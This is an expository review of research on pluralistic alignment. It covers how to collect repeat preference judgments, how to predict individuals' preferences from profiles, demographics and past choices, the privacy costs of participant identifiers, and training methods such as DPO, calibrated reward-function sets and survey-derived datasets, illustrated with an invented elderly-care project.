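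Excluding people who change their answers can fail even when many of them have no view. In the earlier case, 240 of the 1,200 participants always choose A and the other 960 flip a coin. On a repeat, 480 of the coin-flippers change their answer and the organisers remove them. Of the 720 people left, 480 chose A, so A's share rises from 60 to 67 per cent. Two-thirds of those 720 are still coin-flippers, who gave the same answer twice by chance.

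Keeping every answer without its repeat is also a problem, because a developer might then personalise a model to an answer someone gave at random. The organisers should store both answers from each returning participant and publish the repeat rate beside each 60/40 split. For training, they could count a changed answer as half a vote for each option. If a person switched from home care to a residential home, her answers are little basis for tailoring advice to her. But if hundreds of others switched as well, a model that describes the public as largely undecided would be more accurate than one that describes it as firmly divided.

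## Which information about a person predicts their preferences

A woman's repeat answers can show that she reliably prefers home care for the father, but a developer also wants to predict her preferences on questions she hasn't answered. The hypothetical project could store four kinds of information to help make these predictions.

| Information | Example | How a model can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic answers | A woman of 58 with a degree | Apply patterns from similar people |
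| A persistent identifier | Participant 0417 | Learn her habits from her judgments in the training data |
| Past choices | Her choices on 15 other prompts | Read them before predicting the next one |
| A written account of values | "He has a right to take risks" | Read it before predicting |

An identifier only links a person's judgments to each other during training, so it doesn't help a model predict the preferences of someone who isn't in the training data. Past choices and written accounts help with new people too, because a developer can put them in the model's input.

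### Value profiles

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared how well demographics, past ratings and written profiles predict a person's answers. A language model, the encoder, used some of a person's ratings to write a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain those ratings. Another language model, the decoder, used the profile to estimate the probability of each possible answer to a new question.

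The researchers prompted the encoder without training it, partly to keep the profiles readable. They fine-tuned the decoder, a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, on half of the people and tested it on the other half, so the results measure how well each kind of information predicts new people's preferences. For each person, they used a randomly chosen number of ratings (at least two) to write the profile and had the decoder predict the rest.

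#### How they measured useful information

The researchers trained a separate decoder for each kind of information, and one that knew nothing about the person. They measured each decoder's loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the person's real answer. The usable information is the drop in this loss:

usable information = loss without the information − loss with it

Suppose a participant chooses visiting carers. With no information about her, a decoder gives that choice a probability of 60 per cent, for a loss of 0.51. The probability rises to 75 per cent (a loss of 0.29) when the decoder is given her profile, or to 80 per cent (a loss of 0.22) when it is given her past choices instead. Usable information is the reduction in loss, so the profile provides 0.22, about three-quarters of the 0.29 that her past choices provide. The measure depends on the decoder, and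 a better one might extract more from the same profile.

#### What the profiles kept

| Dataset | Task | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | American opinion survey | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| ValuePrism | Moral judgments | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity in chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
| PRISM | Choices between chatbot answers | 1,400 | 8,000 |
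| Habermas-Likert | British opinions | 259 | 3,100 |

Past ratings generally gave the best predictions, followed by profiles and then demographics. On each of the four largest datasets, profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70 per cent of the usable information in the ratings. Profiles written by smaller Gemma models improved predictions on three of the four.

Demographics predicted preferences better than profiles only on OpinionQA, where the demographics included political affiliation and many questions were political. On the other datasets, demographics added little. Giving the decoder both demographics and a profile generally worked best.

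The evidence for profiles is narrower than the list of datasets suggests. ValuePrism's "raters" are values, rights and duties, not people. PRISM is the only dataset with choices between chatbot answers, and its results were noisy because it provided about six ratings per person.

The researchers acknowledge that a profile is also a guess, because different values can lead to the same ratings. An encoder could write the same profile for the two participants described earlier, who chose carers for different reasons. In 80 to 96 per cent of cases, Gemini correctly matched two profiles with the predictions they had been used to make. This shows that the profiles changed predictions in understandable ways, but not that they described the people correctly. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles or create their own.

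Another option is to measure values directly. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used a 57-item questionnaire with 959 Americans. Each item describes a person, and participants rate how similar they are to that person from 1 to 6. The answers give scores for 19 values, adjusted for how high each participant's ratings are overall. The organisers of the invented project could use a shorter questionnaire about duty, safety and independence, then test whether the answers predict choices better than an inferred profile.

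### What demographics add

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn how demographics relate to people's judgments. They used 147,297 ratings in which 2,614 people judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive various texts were. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to predict each person's rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifier for the person, or both.

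When the training data included other ratings by the same people, demographics improved predictions a little and identifiers improved them much more. Adding demographics to identifiers made no substantial difference. For people whose ratings weren't in the training data, neither demographics nor identifiers gave more than a negligible improvement over the text alone.

The researchers then compared people whose combination of attributes was unique with people whose combination was common. Demographics improved predictions mainly for the unique group. The model had apparently used a combination such as "a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a degree" to identify one person, without learning much about how such women rate texts.

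Orlikowski and colleagues studied only Americans and four attributes, which didn't include political views. They also used ratings of texts rather than choices between chatbot answers. Even so, their study is good evidence that collectors shouldn't substitute these four attributes for a person's own judgments.

Other researchers have had more success with demographics. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), adding either demographics or survey answers improved predictions of individual ratings by 10 per cent over a baseline, and adding both improved them by 22 per cent. Orlikowski and colleagues note that identifiers did worse than the text alone in that study. They don't know why the results differ, but suggest that the datasets and model designs may matter. Perhaps people had rated too few texts for a model to learn their habits, whereas demographics let it draw on other people's ratings.

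In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024), demographics improved predictions even when the model also had past ratings and survey answers. But inferring demographics from the survey answers gave much of the same benefit. *ExpertIVS* (2026) found that demographics were almost redundant given detailed accounts of people's values. Removing demographics lowered average accuracy across 12 countries from 90.78 to 90.54 per cent. Demographics were more useful when direct evidence about the relevant value was missing.

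#### Demographic labels in a prompt

Adding a demographic label to a prompt can make a model's predictions worse for the people the label describes. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) prompted 23 open-weight models to rate texts as members of particular groups would, then compared the models' probabilities for the five possible ratings with each group's real ratings.

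Without a label, the models' predictions were closest to the ratings of White, college-educated people. Adding labels tended to move the predictions towards the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. The average effect across groups was small because better predictions for some groups offset worse predictions for others.

In one example, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of an angry comment about abortion laws, and the two groups had the same average. The men's ratings were all near the middle of the scale, while the women's ranged from one end to the other. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, told to answer as a woman, gave the lowest rating a probability of 84 per cent, understating how much the women disagreed. With so few people rating each text, a single example is only an illustration, but the average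 results point to the same problem.

Organisers still need demographics to set quotas, weight responses and check which groups a model serves badly. To predict individual choices in the elderly-care project, they should also ask about caring experience and beliefs about family duty, which relate more directly to the subject than age or education.

### Partial pooling

A person's own judgments are also less useful for prediction when there are only a few of them. Partial pooling, a standard statistical method, estimates each person's preferences separately and then pulls each estimate towards the population average, most strongly for people with little data. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a workshop paper, applies this method to reward models.

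A reward model gives the same answer the same score for everyone, but people use rating scales differently. PEBS therefore predicts a person's rating as α × reward score + β, where β allows for someone who rates everything high or low, and α for someone who spreads their ratings widely or narrowly. It adjusts both numbers by the same rule:

adjusted estimate = ω × person's own estimate + (1 − ω) × population average

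ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is how much the true values vary between people, and V is the uncertainty in one person's estimate. V falls as the person rates more answers, so ω rises towards 1 and the person's own data get more weight.

Suppose people in the invented project rate answers from 0 to 100. For a certain set of answers, the population average would be 60, but one participant's ratings average 80. People's general rating levels have a standard deviation of 10 points, so τ² is 100. One person's ratings vary around their own level with a standard deviation of 20 points, so V is 400 divided by the number of ratings.

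| Ratings by the participant | V | ω | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.2 | 64 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.5 | 70 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.8 | 76 |

Raj tested PEBS on ratings by 1,394 PRISM participants. The table gives the method's typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting ratings it had not used.

| Method | Error in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One adjustment for everyone | 25.52 |
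| A separate adjustment for each person | 23.73 |
| Partial pooling | 23.33 |

Partial pooling reduced the error by 8.58 per cent. Most of this came from learning that some people give higher ratings than others, since adjusting β alone reduced the error by 7.46 per cent. Demographics couldn't replace the individual adjustments. Of six attributes Raj tested, only gender had a detectable relation to β, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation.

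PEBS doesn't improve predictions of which answer a person prefers, because adding a constant to all of a person's scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the answers in the same order. The model correctly predicted 68.3 per cent of choices with or without the individual adjustments. A developer could use PEBS to learn that a participant rates generously, but not that she prefers a residential home when most people prefer carers.

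The adjustment also made predictions worse for 28.1 per cent of people. It moves the estimate for someone with unusual habits and few ratings a long way towards the average, so predictions could get worse for an underrepresented group if its members have rated fewer answers. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters.

### How many judgments each person should make

In the PRISM test, partial pooling began to do better than the single adjustment at 5 ratings per person. Separate adjustments needed about 20 to match the single adjustment. The partial pooling formula should help with any number of ratings if the variances are right, but with around 3 it did worse than the single adjustment, probably because so little data made the estimates of α and β too unreliable.

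Models that read past choices may need even fewer. *P-GenRM* (2026) tested a personalised reward model on choices from Chatbot Arena:

| Past choices per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

Accuracy levelled off at three choices, but this comparison doesn't include a pooled model, so it doesn't show how many choices a personalised model needs before it outperforms a pooled one. Other tests use many more choices per person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) gave models 100 or 150 choices per person from some annotators of Reddit summaries, and 50 from each new annotator.

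The number needed depends on how much people differ. In the invented project, suppose people choose home care on 60 per cent of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. The variance between people is then 0.04, and the average variance of a single choice around a person's own rate is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.04, or 0.20. With n choices, V is 0.20/n, so

ω = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.20/n) = n / (n + 5)

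A participant who chose home care on 12 of 15 prompts has a rate of 80 per cent. The weight on her own rate, ω, is 0.75, so partial pooling with the population average of 60 per cent gives 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60, or 75 per cent. Without partial pooling, a person's own rate predicts their preferences better than the population average once they have made more than 5 choices. If the standard deviation between people were only 10 points, it would take more than 23 choices.

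This arithmetic depends on the prompts being similar. Twenty choices about elderly care are weak evidence of whether someone wants short answers or jokes. To learn several kinds of preference, the organisers would need enough judgments on each.

The project's 20 judgments per person are a reasonable minimum if the developer uses partial pooling. The developer could use 15 to learn each person's preferences and 5 to test the result. A developer who wants to fit a separate model for each person should plan for more, and Community Alignment's median of 67 comparisons per person makes this more feasible. If many participants stop after 3 judgments, a pooled model is safer for them.

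The test should also show that personalisation uses something particular to the person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a good check, which compares how well three models predict a person's unseen choices: one fitted to that person, one fitted to a random other person, and one fitted to everyone. If the other person's model does just as well as the person's own, the individual data have added nothing. Comparing the person's own model with the one fitted to everyone then shows whether personalisation is worth using.

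### What identifiers cost in privacy

To model individuals, organisers must link each person's judgments, and linked records are easier to trace back to that person. Replacing names with random codes does not make the data anonymous if someone's other answers single them out.

Suppose a dataset records two gender categories, eight age groups, three racial groups and three levels of education, giving 144 combinations. If each of 600 participants were equally likely to have any combination, about 9 would have one that nobody else shared. Adding ten regions and whether the person is a carer would give 2,880 combinations and about 487 unique participants. Real populations are less evenly spread, but the risk of identifying someone still grows as organisers add questions.

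Written explanations can also reveal who wrote them. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of four annotators had written a label and its explanation. It was right 57.3 per cent of the time with one annotation and 96.4 per cent with an average of 50, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This is further evidence that people have stable habits of judgment, but picking one person out of 1,200 would be much harder than picking one out of four.

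The content of an explanation may be more revealing than its style. A neighbour could easily recognise a participant who describes her father's two falls, his former job and his village. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) is about re-identifying people in interviews that Anthropic had published. Zhang and colleagues report that annotators for Community Alignment were told that the data should not be traceable to any individual. Organisers should also check the explanations before publication, because people forget such instructions.

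Value profiles also risk revealing beliefs a person may have wanted to keep private. Sorensen and colleagues propose grouping people under a small number of shared profiles. On DICES and OpinionQA, eight shared profiles predicted ratings about as well as individual ones. They were less effective on the hate-speech data and ValuePrism, so organisers would have to test how much accuracy is lost by using shared profiles.

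#### Learning without identifiers

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, try to avoid storing identifiers at all. They tested their method, P3L, only in simulated control tasks, such as driving a car or operating a kitchen robot. Each simulated user had one objective, such as opening the microwave. The method works as follows:

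1. An encoder turns each recorded behaviour into a list of numbers.
2. For every comparison, software subtracts the rejected behaviour's numbers from the chosen one's.
3. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the main directions in which these differences vary.
4. A new user makes some comparisons, and the software gives most weight to the directions that best predict those choices.
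5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy, the rule that controls the car or robot, to score well on the weighted directions.

A version with identifiers also used them to train the encoder. The table shows how often each method predicted users' choices correctly.

| Simulated task | One reward model for everyone | P3L without identifiers | P3L with identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 70.2% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
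| Arm with four targets | 54.7% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid robot | 76.3% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen robot with four jobs | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

Identifiers made a much larger difference to the kitchen robot's behaviour. With two possible jobs, the robot completed the user's preferred one 83 per cent of the time with identifiers and 33 per cent without. With four jobs, the rates were 66 and 5 per cent. A small drop in how accurately choices are predicted can therefore accompany a large drop in how often a robot does the job its user prefers.

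The version without identifiers also seems to learn little from the crowd's preferences. Its encoder doesn't use the choices. Reversing a choice flips the sign of a difference, which affects the directions in step 3 only through the average that principal component analysis normally subtracts. Most of the information about preferences must therefore come from the new user's own comparisons. This fits the earlier proof that pooled, anonymous choices can't be used to measure how much lasting disagreement a group contains.

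Kalra and colleagues show that a system can sometimes adapt to a new user without information about who supplied its training data. They don't show that this works for a chatbot, or for people with several conflicting aims. The new user also has to reveal some preferences, although a developer could keep those on the user's own device.

For now, the organisers of the hypothetical project should keep a persistent code for each participant. They can make the code random, store the record linking it to the recruitment platform separately, and delete that record once they have collected the repeat judgments. A public release could contain the codes, choices, countries and broad age groups. The organisers could share written explanations and detailed demographics only with researchers who sign an agreement not to identify anyone.

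## Which data and training choices teach a model a range of views

After the organisers of the invented project have checked their 24,000 judgments, a developer has to decide how to train on them. The developer could use every judgment or only the majority's choice on each prompt, and could fit one reward model or several. They could also add older survey answers or text written by another model. Several experiments have varied choices like these and measured the trained model, but fewer have measured whether it handles a range of views better.

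### Raters, scales and disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied whose ratings a model learned from, how fine the rating scale was, how they handled disagreement between raters, and which algorithm trained the model. They recruited 1,095 people on Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

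The 1,761 prompts and answers were all about gender. A small model without safety training wrote the answers, and was sometimes told to reply as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. About three people rated each answer, and in 85 per cent of cases they didn't all give the same rating. That figure is high partly because there were five options to choose from. Three people picking at random would all match only 4 per cent of the time.

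Some groups rated the same answers differently:

| Comparison | Quality | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 18% lower for men |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 21% lower for men |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 28% higher for conservatives |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher for conservatives |
| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | 58% higher for Black participants |
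| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher for Black participants |
| Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 41% lower for the older group |

The paper's statement that men rated answers "18% less toxic" refers to a difference in odds. If 40 per cent of women agreed that an answer was toxic, 18 per cent lower odds would mean that about 35 per cent of men agreed. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

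The researchers then fine-tuned seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For DPO, they paired a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as absent (0) or present (1). Two experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its scores about 85 per cent of the time. The table shows how much each version lowered the original models' toxicity scores.

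| Choice | Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two points | −0.198 |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| | Keep the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| | Keep one person's rating | −0.146 |
| | Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |
| Algorithm, training on both qualities | DPO | −0.159 |
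| | GRPO | −0.020 |

#### What the group comparison measured

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

These results are compatible with the higher ratings that conservative and Black participants gave for emotional awareness. DPO uses only the order of two answers, which doesn't change if someone rates everything generously. GPT-4o-mini also applied one standard to every model, so a model that had learned Black participants' idea of emotional awareness perfectly could still score lower if the judge's idea was closer to White participants'. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of raters changes a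 model slightly, but it can't show which model would suit which group.

#### Why keeping every rating helped

Ali and colleagues report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than a majority vote did. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. The full set had 5,475 toxicity ratings, while a majority vote left 1,761 and requiring unanimity left roughly 260.

But averaging also left 1,761 ratings, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 5, a majority vote gives 1 and a rounded average gives 2, so the average still reflects the dissenting rating. The dissenters' ratings therefore seem to have helped reduce toxicity, but keeping them as separate records added little.

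The comparison of scales has a similar limit. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original five-point ratings, and dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. The comparison therefore shows the harm from discarding detail after collection, but not how people would have answered a shorter form.

DPO's large lead over GRPO may not hold in other settings. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on jointly generated answers, the two algorithms were within three points of each other for traditional and survival values.

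#### The safety trade-off

Training on toxicity ratings alone lowered toxicity by 0.243. When the researchers added ratings of emotional awareness, toxicity fell by only 0.159, about a third less, and the model's emotional awareness was not detectably better than after training on toxicity alone.

Ali and colleagues argue that including more people's views makes models safer, because the version that kept every rating reduced toxicity most. Their results support this for toxicity as GPT-4o-mini scores it, in small models answering questions about gender. But a model could avoid toxicity by giving everyone the same bland reply, and none of the experiments measured whether a model covered more views, followed a stated perspective or matched a group's opinions.

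### Fitting several reward functions

Tuning can shrink the share of a minority's preferred answer even when the dataset keeps every judgment. Suppose 70 per cent of participants prefer visiting carers (A) to a residential home (B), and a language model starts out giving the two answers equally often. If a developer tunes it on one reward model with a weak penalty for drift (β = 0.1), it would end up giving A about 4,800 times for every B.

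Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose fitting several reward functions, each of which always prefers one answer or the other. Each function j has a weight αⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The set's predicted share for A is

p̂ = the sum of αⱼ over all functions with rⱼ(A) > rⱼ(B)

The researchers call a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, p̂ matches p, the share of people who prefer A. In practice, they aim for a small average of (p̂ − p)². With equal weights, the best a set can do on the 70/30 split is as follows.

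| Reward functions | Functions that prefer A | Predicted share for A | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.090 |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.040 |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 0 |

A developer could tune a separate language model on each of the ten functions and pick one of the models at random for each request. If each tuned model gives the answer its function ranks higher, users will get A about 70 per cent of the time and B about 30 per cent.

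Ten functions can easily match the split on one pair of answers, but matching several pairs is harder because the same functions must divide 7–3 on this prompt, 6–4 on another and 9–1 on a third, while each gives every answer a consistent score.

#### What the theory guarantees

Assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists do, Halpern and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt with known shares for every pair. But an approximately calibrated set can be small. Keeping the average squared error below ε requires a number of functions proportional to 1/ε, regardless of population size.

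If k people drawn at random each supply a reward function, much as in a poll, the expected squared error for one pair is p(1 − p)/k, at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, it is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. A carefully chosen set can do better than a random one, as the ten functions in the table do.

A further proof shows that removing extreme functions, those that disagree with people much more often than the best single function does, reduces accuracy by a limited amount. This guarantee is weak for contested questions. If the best function already disagrees with people 30 per cent of the time, another counts as extreme only when it disagrees with them about 90 per cent of the time, and the proof limits the total weight of such functions to half. Removing extreme functions is also risky for pluralistic data, because a function that accurately represents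 a small minority will disagree with most people.

The number of judgments per pair limits how well anyone can measure calibration. With n people per pair, chance alone adds p(1 − p)/n to the measured error. For a 70/30 split, that is 0.053 with 4 people and 0.002 with 120.

#### How the researchers fitted and tested the functions

The researchers fit one function at a time:

1. They train a reward model on the share of people who preferred each answer, instead of on the majority's choice.
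2. They calculate how far its predictions are from those shares.
3. They train another reward model on the remaining errors and add it to the set.
4. They adjust all the weights to fit the shares as closely as possible, then repeat from step 2.

They tried this on four datasets, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

| Dataset | Pairs of answers | Judgments per pair | Average size of the majority |
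|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 people | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 people | 74% |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 people | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 reward models | 76% |

On prompts kept out of training, sets of two to four functions matched the shares better than an ideal single function that always picked the majority's answer. Improvement tapered off at around six functions. The result is impressive in that the ideal function knew the majority's choice on every test pair. But always picking the majority is a weaker baseline than an ordinary reward model, which can predict a probability of 70 per cent. The stronger argument for several functions is that they can keep the split through tuning.

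The researchers generated 100 answers to a prompt and checked which one each function ranked highest, rather than tuning a language model on each function. The top-ranked answers often differed, but within a narrow range. On the question of whether the Bible is based on facts, five functions ranked five different answers highest, but all five were cautious and differed mainly in tone and emphasis. One model wrote all the answers, so the functions could only select from the views in its output.

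#### What vote shares leave out

The method needs no participant identifiers, which avoids the privacy risks of linked records, but nobody knows whom a function represents. A function could match the preferences of religious participants on one prompt and secular participants on another. Vote shares alone can't identify the real mix of people behind them, so Halpern and colleagues aim only to find a set of functions that fits those shares.

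The method also can't separate firm views from random clicks. In the earlier case where 240 participants always choose A and the other 960 flip a coin, four of ten equally weighted functions would rank a residential home higher, although no participant holds that view.

Pairwise comparisons may also fail to show which answer people like best. Suppose participants compare A, B and a third answer, C, in which the father moves in with his daughter, and every pair splits evenly. Half the participants might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so nobody likes B best. Or all six possible orders might be equally common, so a third of participants like B best. Only rankings or choices among all three answers could distinguish these cases, and the researchers recommend collecting such data.

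They describe three ways to use a calibrated set of tuned models, one for each kind of pluralism. A system could show answers from all the models, use the model that best fits a user's stated preference, or choose a model at random according to the weights. Their tests mainly concern the third use.

### Training on existing survey answers

A developer who wants a model to match a population's opinions may not need to collect new judgments. Opinion surveys already record what share of each group picks each answer, and pollsters have weighted many of them to match the population. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) turned such surveys into a dataset called SubPOP, with 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairings of a question with a group of Americans, such as people who live in the South.

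Each training example gives the model a question and a description of the group. The model assigns a probability to every answer option, and training moves these probabilities towards the group's real shares. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is an option's real share and q the model's probability for it. This loss is especially high when a model drops a rare answer. Suppose a group splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent. Predictions of 70, 29 and 1 and of 61, 29 and 10 each put 9 percentage points in the wrong place. The loss is 0.156 for the prediction that nearly loses the smallest group and 0.022 for the other.

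The training questions came from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The researchers tested the models on Pew surveys they had left out of training and on the General Social Survey, which another institution runs. They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the predicted probability would have to move along the answer scale to match the real answers. If most people said "somewhat likely", a prediction of "very unlikely" counts as a bigger mistake than "very likely". The table gives the distances for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

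| Prediction | Pew surveys left out of training | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3, told which group to answer for | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 after training on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A sample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Suh and colleagues report that training reduced the distance between models' answers and people's real answers by 32 to 46 per cent across four models. Compared with the best prompt for each model, their results imply a reduction of 32 to 42 per cent. On the Pew questions, a trained model with 7 billion parameters had a distance of 0.106, against 0.138 for the untrained model with 70 billion, so the right data helped more than a tenfold increase in size for this task. The best trained model was still about three times as far from the real answers as a second sample of people would be.

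The researchers also compared their method with Modular Pluralism, which trains separate models on text from different communities. Modular Pluralism's distance on the Pew questions was 0.285, worse than giving every option the same probability. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since Modular Pluralism's designers had judged it by how often it picked a group's most popular answer.

SubPOP teaches a model to predict answers to multiple-choice questions, whereas a chatbot has to write advice. A model could learn that 60 per cent of a group favours home care and still advise everyone to look at residential homes. The data also describe groups of Americans, so they can't show what any one person prefers. Suh and colleagues present their method as an aid to survey design, not a replacement for participants. The organisers of the invented project could use it to find groups worth recruiting in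 larger numbers before paying for 24,000 judgments.

### Turning survey answers into preference data

DPO can't learn from a ticked box in a survey, because it needs a prompt and two answers. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, had language models write them. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. From its 59 groups of related questions they kept 41 about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing. They then processed each person's answers in three steps:

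1. A language model reads the person's demographic details and their answers to one group of questions.
2. It writes five requests for advice that this person might send to a chatbot. For each, it writes a reply that fits the survey answers and another that goes against them.
3. A model expands both replies to the length of ordinary chatbot answers.

The researchers used three models for the writing, chosen at random, to avoid the habits of any one of them. The released data cover 20 countries, with 100 people from each, selected to match the country on age, sex and education. The paper gives the total as roughly 500,000 triplets of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. (Five for each of 41 question groups and 2,000 people would make 410,000.)

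The generated text kept much of the variation in the survey answers. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a person came from 89 per cent of the time using their survey answers and 78 per cent of the time using the generated text, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. People within a country also differed from one another about as much in the generated data as in the survey.

#### What the trained models learned

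The researchers used DPO to train a separate version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each of five countries. They tested each version on 900 everyday dilemmas, such as whether bonuses should depend on merit. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the averages with each country's scores in GLOBE, a study of middle managers in 62 societies.

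Training reduced the average error by amounts ranging from 15.7 per cent for Japan to 27.7 per cent for India. These percentages are relative to the untrained model, although the paper's abstract describes the improvement as relative to "strong baselines". Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1 to 6 per cent. Training for Brazil reduced the error by 6 to 7 per cent on two models from another family, Qwen.

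Community Alignment was a rival source of training data for two of the countries. It helped moderately in India and not in Brazil, although it supplied more training pairs than PLURAL in both. For India, the researchers also ran their method on invented personas in place of survey respondents:

| Training data for India | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| About 5,000 triplets from invented personas | 1.213 | −7.0% |
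| 5,000 triplets from survey respondents | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| All triplets from Indian respondents | 0.943 | −27.7% |

This is the best evidence that real survey answers add something the generating models don't supply. But the invented personas, which used no survey answers, gave more than a third of the improvement at the same size.

Much of the improvement seems not to have been specific to each country. Two countries' real profiles differed by 0.494 points on average, while the models trained for them differed by only 0.089. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that DPO kept about 18 per cent of the variation between countries.

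Their figures also limit how much the choice of country can have mattered. If another country's model is 0.089 points from the Indian one, as in an average pair, its error for India can be at most 1.032 (0.943 + 0.089), which is still 21 per cent better than no training. At least three-quarters of India's improvement would therefore remain after training on the other country's data. The training may mostly have moved every model in the same direction.

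The training algorithm seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, the models kept 23 per cent of the variation after one pass through the data and 30 per cent after two. A developer who wants models to stay distinct should therefore test supervised fine-tuning on the same records before collecting more.

#### The blind test with people

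The researchers recruited 176 evaluators on Prolific in India, Brazil and Japan. Each evaluator saw ten dilemmas, with two answers to each, and picked the answer more typical of values commonly held in their country, without knowing which model had written each one. The table shows how often they picked the answer from the model trained on PLURAL.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
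|---|---|---|---|---|
| The untrained model (104 people) | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| A model trained on Community Alignment (72 people) | 62% | 52% | – | 57% |

The results for Brazil and the overall comparison with Community Alignment could be due to chance. The researchers also selected the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the gaps would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

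The question limits what the test can show about pluralism. People can recognise an answer as typical of their country because it repeats a stereotype. Most of the Indian and Brazilian evaluators were also men under 40. The evaluators said which answer fitted their own values too, but the researchers report only which answer they thought fitted their country. One Japanese participant wrote that Japan values harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression, so a model trained on the average for Japan would not suit them.

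#### Scale against the generating model's assumptions

Having people judge half a million pairs at 45 pence each would cost £225,000, which is more than the invented project's budget allows. Generated triplets make this scale possible, but they still come from only 2,000 people. Writing five scenarios from one set of answers adds text but no new opinions. With 100 people per country, an evenly split answer has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, however many scenarios the models write. Nearly every country in the survey has at least 1,000 respondents, so using all of them would cut the margin to about 3 points.

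The generating model also fills in whatever the survey leaves out. Suppose a woman agrees with a survey statement that adult children have a duty to look after their parents. The model might write a question about a father who keeps falling, with moving in with his daughter as the preferred answer and moving to a residential home as the rejected one. But the woman never compared those answers, and she might think that finding her father a good home and visiting often fulfils the duty.

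Agarwal and colleagues read 50 triplets and judged that 98 per cent followed the person's survey answers. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as low as 89 per cent. They also found some odd details, such as a cannabis shop in a story set in Japan, where the drug is illegal. They could check whether a triplet fit the survey answers, but not whether the respondent would choose the answer marked as preferred.

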